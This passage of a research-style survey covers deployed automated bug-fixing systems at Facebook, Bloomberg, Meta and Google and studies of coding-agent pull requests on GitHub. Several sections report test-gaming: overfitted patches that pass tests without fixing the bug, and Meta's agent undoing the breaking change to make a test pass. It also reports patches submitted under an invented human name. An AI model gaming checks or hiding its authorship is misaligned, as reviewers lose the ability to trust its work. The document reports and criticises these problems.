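The Bun port could treat the old program's behavior as correct, but a bug fix changes behavior, so somebody must judge whether the new behavior is right. Companies that have deployed automatic bug fixes have mostly left this judgment to engineers, who accept or reject each fix separately. Software usually discards the weakest fixes before an engineer sees them. Published acceptance rates range from 5% to 75%, but they depend so much on this filtering that they are a poor way to compare how well systems repair code.

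### Passing the tests without fixing the bug

Researchers call automated bug fixing "automated program repair". A repair tool starts with a faulty program and a standard of correctness, usually a set of tests, at least one of which fails (Gao, Noller and Roychoudhury, 2022). Many tools try a large number of small edits, such as deleting a statement or copying one from elsewhere in the program, until all the tests pass.

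Tests check only some inputs, so a patch can pass every test and still be wrong. Suppose the shop's only failing test expects three pages for 101 products. A tool could make it pass by adding a line to `page_count` that returns 3 for exactly 101 products, but a shop with 151 products would still lose its last one. Researchers call this overfitting. A reviewer would spot this patch at once, but most overfitted patches are less obvious, which is the main reason a person still has to read them.

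### Learning from past fixes at Facebook

*Getafix* (Bader, Scott and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool that Facebook, now Meta, deployed to fix bugs without relying on tests. The tool learned from fixes that the company's programmers had already made. It started from a warning by Infer, a program that inspects code without running it. A typical warning is that the code may try to use an object that doesn't exist. This error, called a null dereference, often crashes Java programs.

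Getafix compares the code before and after past fixes for the same kind of warning. It groups similar edits into patterns, such as "leave the function early if the object is missing", and keeps some of the surrounding code with each one. When a new warning appears, it uses that code to rank the patterns that could apply.

Getafix applies only the top-ranked fix, then runs Infer again to check that the warning is gone. The top fix passed this check 84% of the time. If it passes, the developer sees the fix next to the warning in the code-review tool and can accept it with a click. Getafix runs no tests, partly because they would take too long and partly because the developer's code may not be ready for them yet.

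Over three months, developers addressed about 250 null dereference warnings that came with a suggested fix, and they accepted 106 of the suggestions, or 42%. They accepted around 60% for two other types of warning. The 250 includes only warnings that developers addressed in some way, so the 42% apparently leaves out any they ignored.

Many of the refused suggestions were nearly right. In about 9% of cases the developer wrote a fix that did the same thing with different code, and in another 10% the developer used a pattern that Getafix knew but had not ranked first. In a further 10%, the developer silenced the warning by adding an assertion, a statement that the object always exists. Facebook had stopped Getafix from suggesting assertions because it did not want to encourage people to suppress warnings. Allowing them would probably have raised the acceptance rate but made the tool worse.

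A fix that removes a warning can still do harm. For example, a function that returns early when an object is missing no longer crashes, but it also skips the rest of its work. Whether that matters depends on code the reviewer may not be looking at. Bader and colleagues rely on the human reviewer to catch such cases.

Getafix also supplied candidate fixes to another Facebook system, SapFix, which handled failures that appear when a program runs. When Sapienz, the company's automated testing system for mobile apps, found a crash, SapFix prepared a fix and sent it to the engineer responsible for the code. Marginean, Bader and colleagues (2019) observed in *SapFix* that developers may prefer to "clone-and-own" a proposed fix, copying it into a change of their own. Counting accepted fixes misses these cases, just as counting merges missed the Bloomberg teams that reused generated migrations in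 their own pull requests.

In *User-Centric Deployment of Automated Program Repair at Bloomberg*, Williams, Mechtaev and colleagues (2023) credit SapFix with first showing that a company could automate repair from end to end at scale, though only for a narrow class of defects.

### A bot under a person's name

Unlike the engineers at Facebook, the maintainers who received patches from Repairnator, a research project, did not know that a tool had written them. Repairnator watched open-source projects on GitHub for failing tests, generated patches and, as Williams and colleagues note, reported them through pull requests. Its developers submitted the patches under an invented name, Luc Esape, because they expected maintainers to judge a program's work differently from a colleague's. In 2018, the developers reported that maintainers had merged five of the patches.

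Disguising the patches as a person's work made the test fairer, but it hid their origin from reviewers. A maintainer who believes a person wrote a patch may assume that the author understood the bug and could explain the choice of fix. Maintainers also could not choose whether to spend time on someone's experiment.

### What developers said they would trust

*Trust Enhancement Issues in Program Repair* (Noller and Gao, 2021) reports a June 2021 survey that asked 103 people who worked in software development how they would use a repair tool. While 72% were willing to review its patches, 72% would also look at no more than five before losing interest or trust in the tool, and 63% would wait no more than an hour for a result. Most said they usually fix a bug themselves in two hours or less.

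When asked what else would raise their trust in a patch, 93% of respondents chose more test cases, well ahead of formal statements of what the code should do. Most also wanted to see where the tool had located the fault, and some wanted a short explanation of the cause. Noller and Gao concluded that full trust still requires a person to review the patch by hand. Most of the respondents were the researchers' own contacts at companies, so they may have been more open to automated repair than other programmers.

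Noller and Gao then checked whether repair tools of the time could meet these expectations. They ran five tools on 60 real defects with a one-hour limit and read only the first ten patches for each defect. They counted a patch as correct if it did the same thing as the project developers' fix.

Without being told where the fault was, Fix2Fit found patches that passed the tests for 14 defects, but its first ten patches included a correct one for only two of them. CPR did best, with correct patches for eight of the 13 defects where its patches passed the tests, but it had to be given the location of the correct fix. Noller and Gao used the tools' default settings, and longer runs might have produced better results. Still, a developer who gave up after five patches would often have seen only wrong ones.

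### Suggestions inside an open pull request

Bloomberg's experience suggested that timing matters as well as quality. One of its tools opened a new pull request for each old feature flag it removed, and engineers accepted only 5% to 8% of these, compared with 10.5% in a later campaign on Python packaging. Williams and colleagues call such pull requests "blind" because they arrive while the recipient is busy with other work and may concern unfamiliar code.

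Bloomberg built B-Assist to show engineers fixes for code they were already working on. When an engineer opens a pull request, Bloomberg's CI runs several tools that find problems and generate fixes. B-Assist keeps only the fixes on or near lines changed in the pull request. It posts each one as a suggested change, a GitHub review comment that shows the new lines and lets the engineer click to commit them. Engineers who tried a prototype asked for the reason for each fix and the name of the tool that wrote it, so B-Assist added the name and, where the underlying tools could supply it, the reason.

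The researchers interviewed 11 engineers. They showed each engineer ten suggested fixes on prepared code and asked what they would do if the suggestion appeared on their own pull request. The engineers would have accepted 65% of the suggestions unchanged and another 9% after editing them. They would have fixed the problem in their own way in 20% of cases and ignored or rejected the suggestion in about 5%.

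The answers varied with the type of fix. All 11 engineers would have accepted the two formatting fixes and the two fixes to dependencies, such as adding one that was missing. Eight would rather have removed unused code themselves, and five would have ignored a performance improvement. One engineer pointed out that the improvement was in a test file, where speed hardly matters. A reviewer can usually check a formatting fix from the diff alone, but removing unused code requires making sure that nothing else needs it.

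Engineers refused suggestions mostly because the suggestions were unclear, and seldom because they were irrelevant to the engineers' work. That is a point in favor of the filter, but the filter can also leave a fix incomplete, which worried some of the engineers. For example, if an engineer had `paging.py` open in a pull request, B-Assist could suggest rounding the page count up, but it could not suggest deleting the `+ 1` in the New arrivals box, because that line is in a file the pull request did not touch.

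Bloomberg released B-Assist to all its engineering teams in October 2023, and eight teams adopted it in the first week. In its 2026 Pomona project, the company went back to separate pull requests, but a team member started each one, so the team was expecting them.

### Meta's test loop

Language models made it possible to attempt a much wider range of bugs. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's Engineering Agent, which tries to fix tests that have started to fail on the main branch. A simpler, rule-based bot detects the failure, tries to screen out tests that fail at random, and searches recent changes for the one that broke the test. It then opens a task for an engineer, and this automatically starts the agent.

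The agent uses Meta's Llama language model and has 15 tools for searching the code, reading and editing files, and running tests. It sees the result of each step before choosing the next. If it edits a file and the test still fails, it receives the error message and can try again. It also receives any errors that static analysis, the kind of inspection Infer performs, finds in its edits.

Meta tested its agent with and without feedback on 123 past failures that people had already fixed. Without feedback, the agent made the failing tests pass in 28.5% of cases. With feedback from both tests and static analysis, it succeeded in 42.3%, taking about 12 steps per attempt. Given five separate attempts at each failure, it succeeded at least once in 58.5% of cases. In production, Meta allows one attempt to limit cost and delay.

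All of these figures are based on passing tests, so they may include overfitted patches. The benchmark also contained only failures that people had fixed by changing the program and not the tests. In practice, the test sometimes needs to change. For example, an old paging test might expect two pages for 101 products, and an agent could make it pass by undoing the paging fix. Engineers at Meta complained about similar patches from the agent. In response, Meta added a check to flag patches that come too close to undoing the change that broke the test, and let the agent edit some test files.

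### The model that judges the patches

A patch can pass its test and still be one that engineers at Meta would not want, for example because it uses an outdated library. Meta therefore has another language model judge each patch before people see it. The prompt contains ten examples of acceptable patches and ten of unacceptable ones, and the model outputs a reason and a verdict. Approved patches go through Meta's CI before the agent publishes them as diffs, Meta's equivalent of pull requests.

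To test the judge, engineers labeled 244 of the agent's patches by hand and found 57 acceptable. The judge rejected 72 of the 187 unacceptable patches and 11 of the 57 acceptable ones. Meta chose this balance because it wanted to be fairly sure that a rejected patch was bad.

| Patches | Without the judge | After the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Shown to reviewers | 244 | 161 |
| Acceptable | 57 | 46 |
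| Share acceptable | 23% | 29% |

The judge was useful as a filter but a poor substitute for a reviewer. It would have reduced the number of patches to review by a third, but seven in ten of the remaining patches would still have been unacceptable.

The published diff goes for review to the engineer whose change broke the test or to the team that owns the test. It comes with the test results, the original task and a link to a log of the agent's steps.

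Between February and April 2025, the agent published 1,589 diffs. Engineers reviewed 1,285 of them, meaning they commented, accepted the diff or asked for changes. They merged ("landed", in Meta's terms) 405 diffs, which is 25.5% of those published and 31.5% of those reviewed.

Maddila and colleagues compare the 25.5% with acceptance rates of 21% to 22% for AI code completion at Meta, and take the comparison as a sign that the agent's solutions are good and that the filters work. This is weak evidence, because a programmer accepts or ignores a completion within moments while typing, and rejecting one takes almost no effort, whereas a reviewer has to spend time on a diff even to reject it.

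### Why engineers refused

The researchers also sorted 100 comments from engineers. Nearly half (47) concerned tests that somebody had already fixed or that failed at random, so the quality of the patch hardly mattered. Meta changed the agent to confirm that a test fails reliably before starting work, and to publish nothing if a person has already attached a fix to the task.

In 19 comments, engineers found a partly correct patch useful, for example because it pointed them to the right file or started a discussion about the right approach. One engineer wrote that the fix was "in the right direction" but that each case needed its own analysis, and offered to do the work. If such an engineer writes a separate diff, the agent's contribution doesn't count toward its land rate, as with SapFix's cloned fixes.

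Another 11 comments concerned facts about the running product that the agent could not see. One patch would have removed a flag that a program was still using. The agent had made its test pass, and only someone who knew how Meta used the flag could tell the patch was wrong.

Some diffs waited because nobody felt able to judge them. "I have no context on this so probably can't review it," one engineer wrote, before asking a colleague to find someone suitable. To raise the review rate, Meta worked with other teams on incentives for reviewing AI-written code and rewrote the diffs' titles and descriptions to explain the agent's reasoning better. A higher review rate doesn't necessarily improve the quality of reviews, particularly if the people who respond to the incentives know no more about the code. The comments are not a random sample, since engineers chose whether to leave them.

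### Google's narrower tasks

Google's researchers also built a repair agent, Passerine, which was not yet in production when Maddila and colleagues compared it with Meta's agent. In Google's offline tests, Passerine was three times as likely to fix bugs from machine-generated reports as bugs reported by people.

Some of the machine-generated tasks came from sanitizers, tools that check a running program for errors such as misuse of memory. The others involved a test whose result depends on which test ran before it. Reports of this second kind list both tests, with a note that they share data, so the agent can tell where to look and roughly what to do. Meta's failures could come from a bug in the program, a bug in the test, a changed dependency or chance, and the agent had to work out which.

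Google researchers have since tried two ways to avoid showing engineers weak patches. One model screens out bugs that the agent is unlikely to fix, so the agent never attempts them. Another rejects finished patches that probably don't fix the bug. Skipping hard bugs raises the share of patches that succeed without making the agent any better at fixing bugs.

### Why the acceptance rates cannot be ranked

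| System | Accepted | Out of | Rate | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getafix, null dereferences | 106 | About 250 warnings that developers addressed | 42% | Three months, reported in 2019 |
| Bloomberg's flag-removal tool | Not published | Separate pull requests | 5–8% | Reported in 2023 |
| B-Assist | 82 | 110 answers in interviews | 75% | 2023 |
| Meta's Engineering Agent | 405 | 1,589 published diffs | 25.5% | February–April 2025 |
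| Meta's Engineering Agent | 405 | 1,285 reviewed diffs | 31.5% | February–April 2025 |

B-Assist has the highest rate partly because its engineers were only saying what they would do with prepared examples, four of which were formatting and dependency fixes. Williams and colleagues contrast the 5–8% from everyday use with earlier rates of 42% to 50%, which they attribute to controlled studies whose participants were inclined to accept. That explanation fits the B-Assist interviews better than Getafix's 42%, which came from ordinary use at Facebook.

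Meta's 25.5% counts the 304 diffs that nobody reviewed as failures. Getafix's 42% apparently excludes the warnings that developers ignored, so the closer comparison is Meta's 31.5%, which leaves out the unreviewed diffs. The tasks still differ, because Getafix offers a one-click fix for a known kind of warning, while the other repairs might involve any part of Meta's code.

Filtering also affects these rates. If Getafix had shown the 16% of top-ranked fixes that failed its check, and developers had rejected them all, its acceptance rate would have been about 35%. In Meta's benchmark, the judge raised the share of acceptable patches from 23% to 29% but rejected 11 good ones. A much stricter judge might have passed only ten patches, nine of them good. That would have raised the share to 90% but given engineers nine good fixes instead of 46.

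A company can therefore raise its acceptance rate by showing reviewers fewer fixes, which may be the right choice if they have little time or little trust in the system. Judging the system itself requires knowing how many bugs it attempted, and Meta did not report that number for the three months in production.

Facebook also measured whether suggested fixes led developers to resolve more warnings. Of the two warning types other than null dereferences, developers fixed 4% more warnings of one type and 12% more of the other when a suggested fix appeared, about 80 additional warnings a month. These figures include fixes that developers wrote themselves after seeing a suggestion, and a tool can't improve them by showing fewer suggestions.

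## Which agent pull requests have been studied, and how large are they?

Meta could count its agent's diffs exactly because it ran the agent itself. Researchers who study public projects have to identify agent pull requests by the marks agents leave on them. Most of their evidence comes from five agents on GitHub in the first seven months of 2025. In that sample, the typical agent pull request changed about 90 lines in three files, roughly as much as the typical pull request by a person. Studies disagree about whether agents or people write larger pull requests, mainly because they compare the agents with different groups of people.

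### The marks that agents leave

Most of the studies use AIDev, which finds each agent's work with a single search rule. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, list the rules and the date from which they applied each one:

| Agent | What the search looks for | Applied from |
|---|---|---|
| Devin | Devin's bot account as the author | December 24, 2024 |
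| Copilot | A branch name beginning with `copilot/`, and Copilot's account as the author | January 1, 2025 |
| Cursor | A branch name beginning with `cursor/` | January 1, 2025 |
| Claude Code | The words "Co-Authored-By: Claude" in the pull request's text | February 24, 2025 |
| Codex | A branch name beginning with `codex/` | May 16, 2025 |

A bot account is the most reliable of these marks, because people don't normally post from one. Branch names are easier to change. A developer who runs Codex on their own machine can name the branch `paging-fix`, and AIDev will not include the pull request. A person fixing the text cursor in an editor might name a branch `cursor/blink-rate`, and AIDev would count their pull request as an agent's work.

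AIDev's rule for finding Claude Code pull requests probably missed many of them. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* searched for a different phrase, "Generated with Claude Code", and found 797 pull requests from the agent's first nine weeks, in repositories with at least ten stars. (GitHub users give stars to projects they like, so stars are a rough measure of popularity.) AIDev's first version covered 17 weeks and repositories with any number of stars, but had only 1,509 pull requests by Claude Code.

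No single kind of trace identifies every agent's work. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, searched GitHub in October 2025 for traces of more than 30 tools. They found about 2.7 million commits with one of Claude Code's email addresses, but only about 21,000 matches for branch names beginning with `claude/`. For Codex, they found 2.1 million matches for its branch names but only 305 commits with its email address, so a search of commits alone would have missed nearly all of its work.

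Other tools need their own rules. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, found the words "Generated by Replit" in 385,668 commits. Aider, another coding tool, adds its name to the developer's in the commit record, and the census found 355 such developers. *Agentic Much?* (2026) uses 196 rules to cover 63 agents. Nearly half of those rules match files, such as an agent's settings, which show that somebody has used an agent in the repository but not which pull requests it wrote. The researchers also checked by hand about 400 each of the flagged commits, files and pull requests. Such checks catch wrong matches but can't find unmarked agent work.

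Some agent-written work has no label identifying it, since the co-author line is optional in Claude Code and was off by default in Codex. Robbes and colleagues consider it essentially impossible to tell from a repository whether someone used code completion tools, which propose lines as a programmer types. Searches for pull requests also miss commits that go straight to the main branch. *Agent or Human?* (2026) tried to recognize agents' commits by their content, using 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories. It found that they differ from people's mainly in the length of the commit message, which suggests that the code itself is little help in identifying them.

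### AIDev and its limits

The version of *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) that most later studies use has 932,791 pull requests by the five agents, collected from 116,211 public repositories up to August 1, 2025. The first version ended on June 22 with 456,535 pull requests, so the dataset doubled in under six weeks. Codex wrote 90% of the pull requests in the first version, although it was only five weeks old when that version ended.

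AIDev also has the comments, reviews, commits and diffs for 33,596 of the pull requests, which come from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars. Studies of size mostly use this subset because they need that detail. It covers December 24, 2024, to July 30, 2025. Codex made 65% of the subset's pull requests, Copilot 15%, Devin 14%, Cursor 5% and Claude Code 1%. An average over all agents in the subset therefore mostly describes Codex in its first eleven weeks.

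A 2026 conference on mining software repositories used the AIDev dataset for its annual research challenge, which led to many short papers on the same pull requests. Agreement among these papers is weaker evidence than it looks, because any quirk of the sample affects all of them.

The pull requests are also unevenly spread across repositories and developers. In the subset, 83% of them come from the 404 repositories that have at least ten agent pull requests each. In the first version, one developer submitted 164 agent pull requests in three days, compared with 176 that they had written without an agent in three years. A few very active users or projects can therefore shift the averages considerably.

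Pull requests outside the sample may look different. AIDev has no private repositories, where colleagues often review each other's code under company rules. The subset also leaves out projects with 100 stars or fewer, which account for more than 96% of AIDev's pull requests. Many of those projects probably have one developer, who can accept a very large change because nobody else has to read it.

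The agents have changed too. Newer models may take on bigger tasks, which would make pull requests larger, but Copilot can now split one request across several pull requests, which could make each one smaller. AIDev covers five agents and leaves out others, such as Google's Jules. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) cites a later version of the dataset called AIDev-2.7M, but the size comparisons between agents and people still use pull requests from 2025 or earlier.

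### Who counts as a person

Researchers need human pull requests to judge whether agent ones are large. Li and colleagues sampled 6,628 human pull requests created in 2025 from 818 repositories with at least 500 stars, and later studies use 6,618 of them. The agent pull requests in the subset come from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, so many are from projects for which AIDev has no human pull requests.

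"Human" here means only that the researchers found no sign of an agent. *Agent or Human?* cites a finding that 5.0% of AIDev's human pull requests contain an agent's identifier. Others may contain unmarked agent code. If the agent work in the human group resembles the known agent work, the two groups will look more alike than they are.

Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, built a different baseline from human pull requests in the same repositories and months as the agent ones, excluding bots and anything that AIDev attributes to an agent. The comparison used at most 200 pull requests of each kind per repository, so that a few busy projects would not dominate it. In total, 317 repositories had enough of both kinds for at least one comparison. Russo points out that the human label is inferred by exclusion, so some undetected agent work may remain.

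### Five comparisons of size

Five studies give different answers on how large agent pull requests are. Pham and Ghaleb, like Ogenrwot and Businge, used AIDev's sample of human pull requests for comparison. Russo compared agents with people in the same repositories, as did Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* compared pull requests made with Claude Code to other pull requests by the same developers in the same repositories.

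| Study | Agent pull requests | Compared with | Files changed | Lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ogenrwot and Businge | Merged, five agents | AIDev's human sample | People changed more | People changed somewhat more |
| Pham and Ghaleb | Merged or rejected, five agents | AIDev's human sample | Median 3 for agents, 4 for people | Median 90 for agents, 88 for people |
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | Merged, five agents, Python projects | People in the same repositories | Almost no difference | No clear difference |
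| Russo | Merged or rejected, five agents | People in the same repositories | Median 3 for both | Agents changed somewhat more |
| *On the Use of Agentic Coding* | Merged or rejected, Claude Code | The same authors in the same repositories | Median 2 for both | Median lines added 48 with the agent, 24 without |

Agent pull requests look smallest when compared with AIDev's general sample of human ones and largest when compared with the same authors' other work. The choice of baseline can produce such a difference. Suppose agents and people both make 20-line changes at a small shop and 200-line changes at a large bank. The shop has 90 agent pull requests and 10 human ones, and the bank has 10 agent pull requests and 90 human ones. The combined median is 20 lines for agents and 200 for people, only because the shop uses agents more.

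The public data could have the same problem, since agents may do more of their work in projects where everyone's changes are small. Russo also found that differences between repositories account for more of the variation in size among agent pull requests than among human ones, which is another reason to distrust an average across projects.

### The same pull requests with two answers

Pham and Ghaleb found no significant difference in changed lines between agent and human pull requests, while Ogenrwot and Businge found that people changed more lines. Both studies used AIDev's human sample, and their merged pull requests appear to be the same, because Pham and Ghaleb's merge rates imply exactly the counts that Ogenrwot and Businge analyzed.

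One likely cause is that Ogenrwot and Businge added up the changes in every commit of a pull request. Suppose the author of the shop's paging fix commits its five changed lines and then, after a comment, renames `leftover` to `remainder`. The second commit removes two lines and adds two, so the commits total nine changed lines, but the reviewer's diff still has five. People's pull requests had a median of two commits and agents' had one, so adding up commits probably makes the human changes look larger than the diff a reviewer reads.

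Ogenrwot and Businge found that human and agent pull requests differed most in the number of commits, with more in the human ones. Pham and Ghaleb's medians are also higher for people, but the size of that difference is doubtful because they report 440,295 commits for the merged agent pull requests, while Li and colleagues list only 88,576 for the whole subset, merged or not. The larger figure probably counts a commit once for each file it edits.

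The two studies also differ in whether they include rejected pull requests. Pham and Ghaleb included them and found that agents' and people's pull requests were about the same size. Ogenrwot and Businge used only merged ones and found that agents' were smaller. The two studies that compared agents with people within repositories show the same pattern. Russo included rejected pull requests and found that agents changed somewhat more lines, while Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used merged ones and found no difference. Projects may reject agents' larger pull requests more often than people's, which would explain the pattern, though the studies also differ in other ways.

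Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with the same number of merged human ones, all from Python projects. They collected data until November 20, 2025, later than the other studies did. They divided the period in which each repository had used agents into four parts and drew equal numbers of agent and human pull requests from each part, dropping any part in which only agents or only people had merged pull requests. They used less than a third of the 7,293 merged agent pull requests they had found, so projects where agents do most of the work have little weight in the result.

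### When the same person writes both

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* matches the two groups most closely. It compares 567 pull requests made with Claude Code to 567 that the same developers made without it, across 157 projects. The Claude Code pull requests added twice as many lines at the median, and differences between projects or developers' habits can't explain this. The median number of deleted lines was nearly the same, at 7 against 8. These figures describe the pull requests as first submitted, before reviewers asked for changes.

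But the developers gave the agent different work. Researchers sorted a sample of the merged pull requests by hand and found that 18.8% of the agent's pull requests included tests, compared with 4.5% of the developers'. Refactoring, which reorganizes code without changing what it does, appeared in 24.9% of the agent's and 14.9% of the developers'. The agent's pull requests also combined several purposes more than three times as often. If a developer fixes the page count in five lines and Claude Code fixes it in five lines with a 40-line test, the agent's pull request is nine times as long, but the reviewer may find it easier to check.

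The matching also has weaknesses. The researchers left out 176 agent pull requests because they couldn't find enough human ones by the same authors. To find human matches for the rest, they went back as far as April 2024, about ten months before Claude Code came out, and some of the projects may have needed different work then. Nobody can tell from these data whether an agent writes more code than a person for the same task. That would take an experiment in which both do the same work.

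In an older sample that Kudrjavets and colleagues used to study merge times, the median pull request changed 22 lines. The AIDev medians are much higher, at 90 lines for agents and 88 for humans. Since human pull requests are also larger in AIDev, and the projects and years differ, the gap between the samples has little to do with agents.

### Differences between agents

The products differ more than the overall averages show. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used Cliff's delta to compare each agent's merged pull requests with those by people in the same repositories. Across all possible pairs of one agent pull request and one human one, delta is the share in which the agent's is larger minus the share in which the person's is larger. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that neither group tends to be larger. An asterisk marks differences too small to distinguish from chance.

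| Agent | Changed lines | Files changed | Commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | +0.29 | +0.26 | +0.07* |
| Devin | +0.27 | +0.03* | +0.34 |
| Cursor | −0.04* | −0.13 | +0.01* |
| Codex | −0.10 | −0.04* | −0.26 |
| Copilot | −0.17 | −0.19 | +0.17 |

Claude Code's delta of 0.29 for changed lines means that its pull request was larger in about 64% of the pairs, ignoring ties. This agrees with the finding that the same developers added more lines with Claude Code than without it. The average over all agents hardly reflects this, because Claude Code has so few pull requests in AIDev. Its figures are also the least certain, because the data that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues collected include only 166 of its merged pull requests.

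Agents differ more from one another in pull request size than they do from people. When a Claude Code pull request was paired with a Copilot one, the Claude Code one had more changed lines in roughly three-quarters of pairs. Developers may give Claude Code larger tasks, though. The agents also often work in different repositories. In one of Russo's samples, 285 of 392 repositories had pull requests from only one of the five agents, which makes it hard to separate an agent's habits from those of the projects that use it.

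The number of commits is a particularly poor guide to how much there is to read. Codex's pull requests may have few commits because a pull request from its cloud version normally comes after the work is done, so earlier attempts leave no commits. Copilot's later work on a draft, by contrast, appears as further commits. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest instead that Codex's code needs less correction, but the first explanation is simpler.

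Line counts also don't measure how complicated a change is. Li and colleagues (2025) found that agents' pull requests changed the code's cyclomatic complexity less often than people's did. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of separate paths through a piece of code, so adding an `if` raises it but adding a line of documentation does not.

### One company's figures

The public medians are well below the 400-line limit that many teams use, so they provide little evidence that agents routinely send reviewers enormous changes. The software company Lunar Logic had a different experience. *We 3.5x'd Our Pull Requests with AI* compares two of the company's projects, which had similar complexity and team size. In the earlier project, developers wrote the code with help from autocomplete and ChatGPT. In the later one, Claude wrote all the code, while the engineers wrote prompts and reviewed the results.

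| Size of pull requests | Earlier project | Claude project |
|---|---|---|
| Median changed lines | 66 | 210 |
| Mean changed lines | 232 | 817 |
| 90th percentile | 600 | 1,799 |
| Share that were tiny, such as one-line fixes | 1 in 5 | 1 in 20 |
| Share that were big | 13% | 33% |

The mean in each project is about four times the median because a few very large pull requests raise it. The largest in the Claude project had more than 30,000 changed lines. The median also tripled, so the typical pull request grew too. Tiny fixes may have become rarer because an agent that is already editing a file can easily include them in a larger change. If so, reviewers would get fewer of the easiest pull requests and more large ones, in which they probably find a smaller share of the defects.

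These figures come from two projects at one firm, with a few hundred pull requests. Only some of the engineers worked on both projects, and the company did not compare the same team on the same code before and after it adopted Claude. Both projects were new, and new projects tend to add whole features at a time, which may explain why even the Claude project's median is more than twice the one in AIDev. The author had previously claimed that pull requests had grown tenfold, then checked the data and published the smaller figure, which is some reason to trust the numbers.

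## How often are agent pull requests merged, and why are others closed?

By the end of July 2025, projects had merged 71.5% of the agent pull requests in AIDev's popular subset. Codex opened most of them, and the merge rate for the other four agents together was about 51%. Both figures are poor measures of how well agents write code, because agents open pull requests at different stages of the work, and the person who asked for a change is often the one who merges it. Researchers who read closed pull requests found a visible fault in the code in only a quarter to two-fifths of them. Many of the others had no explanation.

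### Merge rates by agent

Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, counted the merged pull requests in the subset:

| Agent | Pull requests | Merged | Merge rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 18,004 | 82.6% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 1,005 | 65.2% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 271 | 59.0% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 2,595 | 53.8% |
| Copilot | 4,970 | 2,139 | 43.0% |
| All five | 33,596 | 24,014 | 71.5% |
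| All except Codex | 11,797 | 6,010 | 50.9% |

In these rates, pull requests that are still open count as not merged. In *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, Nachuma and Zibran (2026) found that 21.6% of the subset had been closed without a merge and 6.9% were still open. The merge rate among pull requests that were no longer open was therefore 77%.

Open pull requests affect Copilot's merge rate the most. AIDev's records end less than four hours after the newest pull request in the subset, according to Russo, so projects had little time to decide on the latest ones. *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) covers the 8,106 pull requests in the subset that fix bugs. Projects had merged 42.4% of Copilot's and 42.9% of Devin's, but 21.8% of Copilot's were still open, against 3.0% of Devin's. Of the fixes that projects had decided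 on, they merged 54% of Copilot's and 44% of Devin's.

### Allowing for differences between repositories

In July 2026, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues published a ranking that puts Devin last instead of Copilot. They used pull requests in popular Python repositories that had been merged or closed by November 20, 2025. To follow changes over time, they kept only repositories with at least two agent pull requests, which left 9,227 pull requests. Their model accounts for each repository's general tendency to merge and estimates how often an average repository would merge each agent's work.

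| Agent | Pull requests | Share merged | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 191 | 79% | 84.3% |
| Codex | 5,954 | 91% | 73.5% |
| Cursor | 521 | 55% | 63.9% |
| Copilot | 1,218 | 70% | 59.6% |
| Devin | 1,346 | 38% | 43.0% |

The model lowers Codex's rate by 17 points. To see how this can happen, suppose a solo developer asks Codex for 1,000 changes and merges 980 of them, while ten other projects each receive 100 Codex pull requests and merge 50. Codex's overall merge rate is 74%, although ten of the eleven projects merge only half. A model that gives each repository its own baseline produces an estimate much closer to the rate in a typical project.

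Devin was already last in the Python data before the adjustment, 33 points behind Copilot. The model halves that gap, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. The figures on bug fixes suggest that the ranking changed mainly because Mazloomzadeh and colleagues left out open pull requests. It may also have changed because they studied only Python projects.

Claude Code's first-place ranking is uncertain. It is based on 191 pull requests in 22 repositories, and the model could not reliably distinguish Claude Code's merge rate from Codex's. Most repositories use only one of the five agents, so there is also little data for comparing agents within the same repository. If Claude Code's users happen to run projects that merge nearly everything, its estimated merge rate will partly reflect those projects rather than the agent.

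Merge rates can also depend on the period studied. In *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026) examined 7,156 closed pull requests from AIDev that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on. Projects merged 61.6% of Devin's and 68.0% of Copilot's. But the Devin data start in December 2024, five months before Copilot's, and Devin's merge rate rose by about 0.8 percentage points a week. In the eleven weeks when all five agents were active, Devin and Copilot both had a merge rate of 68.0%. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues studied a longer period, but only Python projects, and found no consistent trend for Devin. In their model, the chance of a merge hardly changed between the first and last quarters of the time a repository had been using agents (65.4% and 67.7%).

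### Merge rates by type of task

In the data that Ehsani and colleagues analyzed, projects merged 84% of agents' changes to documentation, 79% of changes to CI settings and 74% of changes to build files. They merged 64% of bug fixes and 55% of changes meant to make a program faster. This order makes sense because a reviewer can judge documentation by reading it, but has to run and time a program to know whether it became faster. Mistakes in documentation also do less damage, so reviewers may be less strict about them.

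Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found a similar pattern when they sorted the Python pull requests into 24 topics. Projects often merged more than 90% of changes to automation workflows and dependencies. The rates were lower, in some periods under 60%, for code that connects a program to a language model or evaluates one. These changes have more to do with how the rest of the program behaves, much of which is outside the diff.

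Pinna and colleagues call the type of task a dominant factor, because the gap in merge rate between the best and worst types in their sample was 29 points, more than the gap between agents within most types. Of their 64 comparisons between two agents on the same type of task, only six showed a statistically significant difference. Five of those six were for bug fixes, where projects merged 83% of Codex's pull requests, 80% of Cursor's and 46% of Devin's.

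That conclusion depends on which pull requests are in the sample. In the full subset, projects merged 92% of Codex's documentation changes and 61% of Copilot's, so the gap between agents on one type of task was about as large as the gap between types of task. Pinna and colleagues left out open pull requests and those that nobody else had commented on, which cut Codex's lead over Copilot from 40 points to 10. Their sample is a better guide to what happens when someone responds to a pull request, but it leaves out most Codex pull requests.

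### Compared with people

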